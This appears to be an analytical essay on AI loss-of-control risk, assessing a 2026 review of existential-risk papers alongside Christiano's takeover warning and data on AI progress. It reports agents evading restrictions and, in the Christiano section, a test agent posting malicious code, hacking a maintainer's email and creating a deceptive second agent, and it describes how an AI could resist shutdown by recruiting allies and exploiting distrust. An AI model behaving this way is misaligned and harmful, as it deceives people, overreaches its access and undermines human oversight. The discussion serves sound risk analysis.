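In the interview, von Wendt said that systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. AI companies have since released agents that carry out long tasks, and some of these agents have misbehaved. OpenAI has reported such behaviour in its own models.

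Cases like these support the claim that developers cannot reliably specify what they want. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to prevent its agents from misbehaving, but did not succeed. The cases also make von Wendt's starting point more realistic, since AI now acts over many steps with limited supervision. But an agent can misbehave without strategic awareness, so the cases do not show that these agents took account of themselves in their plans.

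Whether the cases support instrumental convergence depends on why the agents acted as they did. An agent may get round a restriction because it blocks the agent's task, which would fit the thesis. But the agent may instead have misread an instruction as permission, or repeated a habit that its training had rewarded. Researchers could test this by changing the task so that the restriction no longer blocks it. If the agent still evades the restriction, instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation.

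The cases leave open whether an AI could prevent people from correcting it. People noticed and reported these incidents, so they are not examples of what von Wendt means by uncontrollable. But the list cannot include any incidents that nobody detected, and OpenAI chose what to publish.

A pattern of incidents is more informative than a single one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, from normal operation at level 0 to widespread incidents at level 4. Isolated incidents in everyday use are level 2, and consistent patterns across different deployments are level 3. The signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. Even a level 4 incident could end with people switching the system off.

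Heil's description of loss of control as very speculative therefore still fits the claim that an agent could withstand every attempt to stop it. But AI agents acting against their developers' intentions is now a documented problem.

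## What the 2026 review of existential-risk papers found

*AI going rogue?*, the literature study from Heil's project on uncontrollable AI, appeared in early 2026. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) ask what scholars take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. Bareis and Ackerl contributed equally, and Heil is the third author.

The 2026 review drew on a search of Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, on 27 September 2024. Its three authors chose these databases because blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they expected arguments in indexed journals to meet a higher standard. They searched for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search produced 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. Screening the abstracts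 reduced these to 110, and a full reading left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper. They also published the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), so others can check the selection.

Bareis and colleagues apply vision assessment to journal articles. They examine the assumptions that make an imagined future seem plausible, the metaphors and exaggerations that support it, and the complications that writers leave out. Analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, but Bareis and colleagues do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is because they think the futures in this debate are too speculative. In their view, people can judge how plausible such a future is but cannot prove or disprove it.

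### What the papers assume

Many authors in the corpus define AI by comparing it with people, using the Turing test, victories at chess and Go, or lists of skills. Dung, for example, supposes that a dangerous system would have to surpass people in some strategically important fields, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and be fairly competent in many others. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game or a benchmark reveals little about general ability.

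Other authors bring in consciousness. Saavedra-Rivano says the long term begins when AI becomes self-conscious, but concedes that people dispute whether this is possible. Bareis and colleagues noticed that writers who bring in such mental states quickly switch from discussing AI to discussing AGI, which they seldom define. This criticism damages Saavedra-Rivano's argument more than Dung's, because a program could be superhuman at hacking without being aware of anything.

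Many authors treat the timing of loss of control as something they can calculate. In 2019, Turchin put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and assumed that human-level AI would pose an existential risk as soon as anyone built it. Others expect a sudden leap with little or no warning. Bareis and colleagues argue that precise figures make guesses look objective and their authors look like experts, while the idea of a sudden leap suggests that little time remains to act. But they do not check how the estimates were reached or offer evidence of how readers respond to them.

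Most strikingly, Bareis and colleagues report that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, data, server farms, investment or politics on which AI depends. Most present AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. The claim that the papers omit politics may be somewhat overstated, since among those the review cites on expert forecasts, one is about AI governance and policymaking and another is about warning signs for democratic governance. The review also refers to "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell whether a fault appears in 60 papers or 15.

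Some authors in the corpus reject these assumptions. Johnson and Verdicchio complain that a lack of real understanding leaves futurists free to present misleading scenarios. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start from what needs protection, such as the rights to life and security, an approach that would cover today's autonomous vehicles as well as future systems. Leggett compares uncontrolled AI to the corporate market, which already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that research is becoming less productive, hardware is improving more slowly, and ever denser transistors will run into physical limits.

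### Effects on policy

Bareis and colleagues believe that fear of extinction is already influencing politics. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center, a San Francisco organisation, also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable. Critics thought the bill diverted attention from the harm AI was already doing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

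The speech shows that the warning reached a powerful politician, and the bill shows that campaigners could turn it into proposed legislation. But a speech and a failed bill don't demonstrate the political lock-in that the review describes. The review also says that the ties between Vice President JD Vance, the investor Peter Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy. This is a strange example, because Andreessen has publicly dismissed the fear that AI will kill people.

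### The checklist and Christiano's warning

The review ends with a checklist for analysts and policymakers who encounter a claim about existential risk. It has five groups of questions:

- How does the author define AI, and does the case rest on games, benchmarks or comparisons with people?
- Does the author rely on speculative properties such as consciousness, switch from AI to AGI, or treat superhuman ability as inevitable?
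- Does the author present catastrophe as something calculable, and in what tone?
- Does the argument take account of economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
- Do the author or the author's organisation have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 is a good case for trying out the checklist by Bareis and colleagues. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The checklist was published before he spoke, so its application here is this reference's own.

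Christiano defines a takeover in terms of power and does not mention consciousness. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his description of AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", as people do now. In this scenario, anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

Christiano's main example is more anthropomorphic. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It hacked the project maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. Christiano told this as an inner monologue in which the agent wonders whether it can get away with lying. The checklist helps us notice the monologue, but the events involve deception even without it.

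Christiano also moves from today's agents to superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), he put the chance of it within a year at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), part of his evidence was that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The checklist prompts us to ask whether mathematics is another closed world, like chess. In one respect it is, because a computer can check a proof but not a plan to defeat a government. But these results were new, which makes them better evidence of ability than high scores on a test with known answers.

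Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and called the risk over three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. These are rough judgements that depend on what companies and governments do, and they are very hard to test. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, the 10% estimate will look barely worse than the 1% estimate. As the review would lead us to expect, Christiano also demands action with his estimates. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft.

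His warning addresses social and political conditions much better than most of the corpus does. He discusses competition between developers and says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also explains how politics could help an AI resist shutdown. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. An ordinary person might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government was abusing its power.

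Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. His research centre may gain from public alarm, while the pause he wants could cost OpenAI money. These interests conflict, and we can't judge from them whether he is right.

The checklist shows that the weakest part of the warning is the step from mathematical proofs and misbehaving agents to systems that nobody can stop. It does not help decide whether that step is justified, and the incidents with OpenAI's agents did not settle the question either.

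### Are these worries wishful?

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in their corpus are more "wishful worries" than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritize. They take the phrase from Brock, who used it for problems that would be nice to have, as opposed to the real agonies of the present.

This goes further than their evidence. They show that many scholars have argued carelessly for a claim, which is a reason to discount those scholars but does not make the claim false. The corpus also omits preprints and laboratory reports, where much technical research on AI first appears, and everything published after September 2024, so it includes none of the incidents with AI agents described earlier. The authors acknowledge that their databases do not cover all scientific views and suggest that critics of existential risk publish elsewhere, but better arguments for the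 risk may also have been published outside those databases.

Another problem is that the search terms made the review likely to find dramatic papers. A technical paper on deceptive behaviour in language models would not have turned up unless it also mentioned something like extinction or catastrophic risk.

The review also links the debate to wealthy technologists and to longtermism, which it describes as the view that all possible future people are more valuable than those now alive. Longtermists may well reject this description, since many would say that a future person matters as much as a present one and that there could be vastly more future people. People who aren't longtermists can also fear an AI takeover, because it could kill people alive today. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

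The review convincingly warns against papers that assume machines will become conscious, or that give a precise probability of catastrophe without good grounds. It gives much less reason to dismiss arguments that do neither.

### Is AI progress accelerating?

Thorstad's argument about growth includes claims that we can compare with data. One relevant measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times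 as fast.

This counts against the expectation that diminishing research productivity would have slowed AI down by now. But Thorstad disputes the idea that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and nine months of data cannot establish that. The jump may also be a one-time correction. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar point about an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, which may mean only that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later.

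Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Other measures give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on a fourth metric, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

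AI's results in everyday work are more modest than some forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares companies' internal data with projections of the length of task AI can complete with 80% success. The lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly, and say these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

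The recent data therefore weaken Thorstad's claim that progress is slowing, but his doubts about an intelligence explosion remain reasonable.

### Grids, chips and algorithms

In late 2026, the review's call to study material conditions looks sounder than its verdict on the risk. In November the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency found that growth was limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support, and some will never be built. Predictions of how fast AI will develop are seriously incomplete if they ignore these constraints.

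The agency still expects electricity use to double. Such constraints can delay AI without limiting what it can eventually do, particularly if developers get more from the same hardware. Some researchers expect AI to speed up this work by improving its own algorithms, which could produce an intelligence explosion without new chips.

A software intelligence explosion may also face a material obstacle. Some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so researchers cannot discover their full value on small computers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this makes an explosion less likely but guesses that the effect is small. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Bareis and colleagues want this kind of inquiry, although it may make the danger look more plausible.

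### What the numbers are good for

The distrust of probabilities expressed in the review contrasts with the Delphi study of 272 experts mentioned earlier. Those experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. With pragmatic precautions, the estimate for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes was eight percentage points lower, but still 9%.

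In these estimates, a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. A loss of $100 billion would not threaten humanity's survival. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and at least one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Noetel and his co-authors concede that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

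A headline that gave only the 10% figure would have the misleading air of precision that Bareis and colleagues describe. But we can see the problem because the researchers published their numbers and definitions. Describing a risk only in words can be just as misleading, since Christiano's listeners could not know whether a "high risk" meant 5% or 50% until he mentioned a coin flip. It seems better to ask for numbers along with the definitions and reasons behind them than to do without numbers.

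The Delphi results also support some of the review's priorities. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from the centralisation of power at 18%, and 11% even with precautions. Bareis and colleagues complain that the existential-risk literature neglects this risk.

### Sudden takeover or gradual decline

Bareis and colleagues contrast speculative catastrophes with present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and dependence on their infrastructure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms interact over time and weaken institutions, until a shock that people would once have survived causes irreversible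 collapse.

If she is right, someone who works on disinformation or monopoly power may also be reducing existential risk, and governments have less need to choose between present and future dangers. Her account avoids several faults on the checklist because it focuses on social conditions and doesn't require conscious machines or a sudden leap to AGI. But it is speculative. Societies often adapt to new technologies and recover from crises, so its defenders have to show that the harms would reinforce one another faster than people could respond.

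The two kinds of catastrophe could also be connected. Christiano's imagined AI resists shutdown by exploiting distrust between citizens, companies and governments. This would be easier in a society where years of manipulation and disinformation had already destroyed much of their trust in one another.
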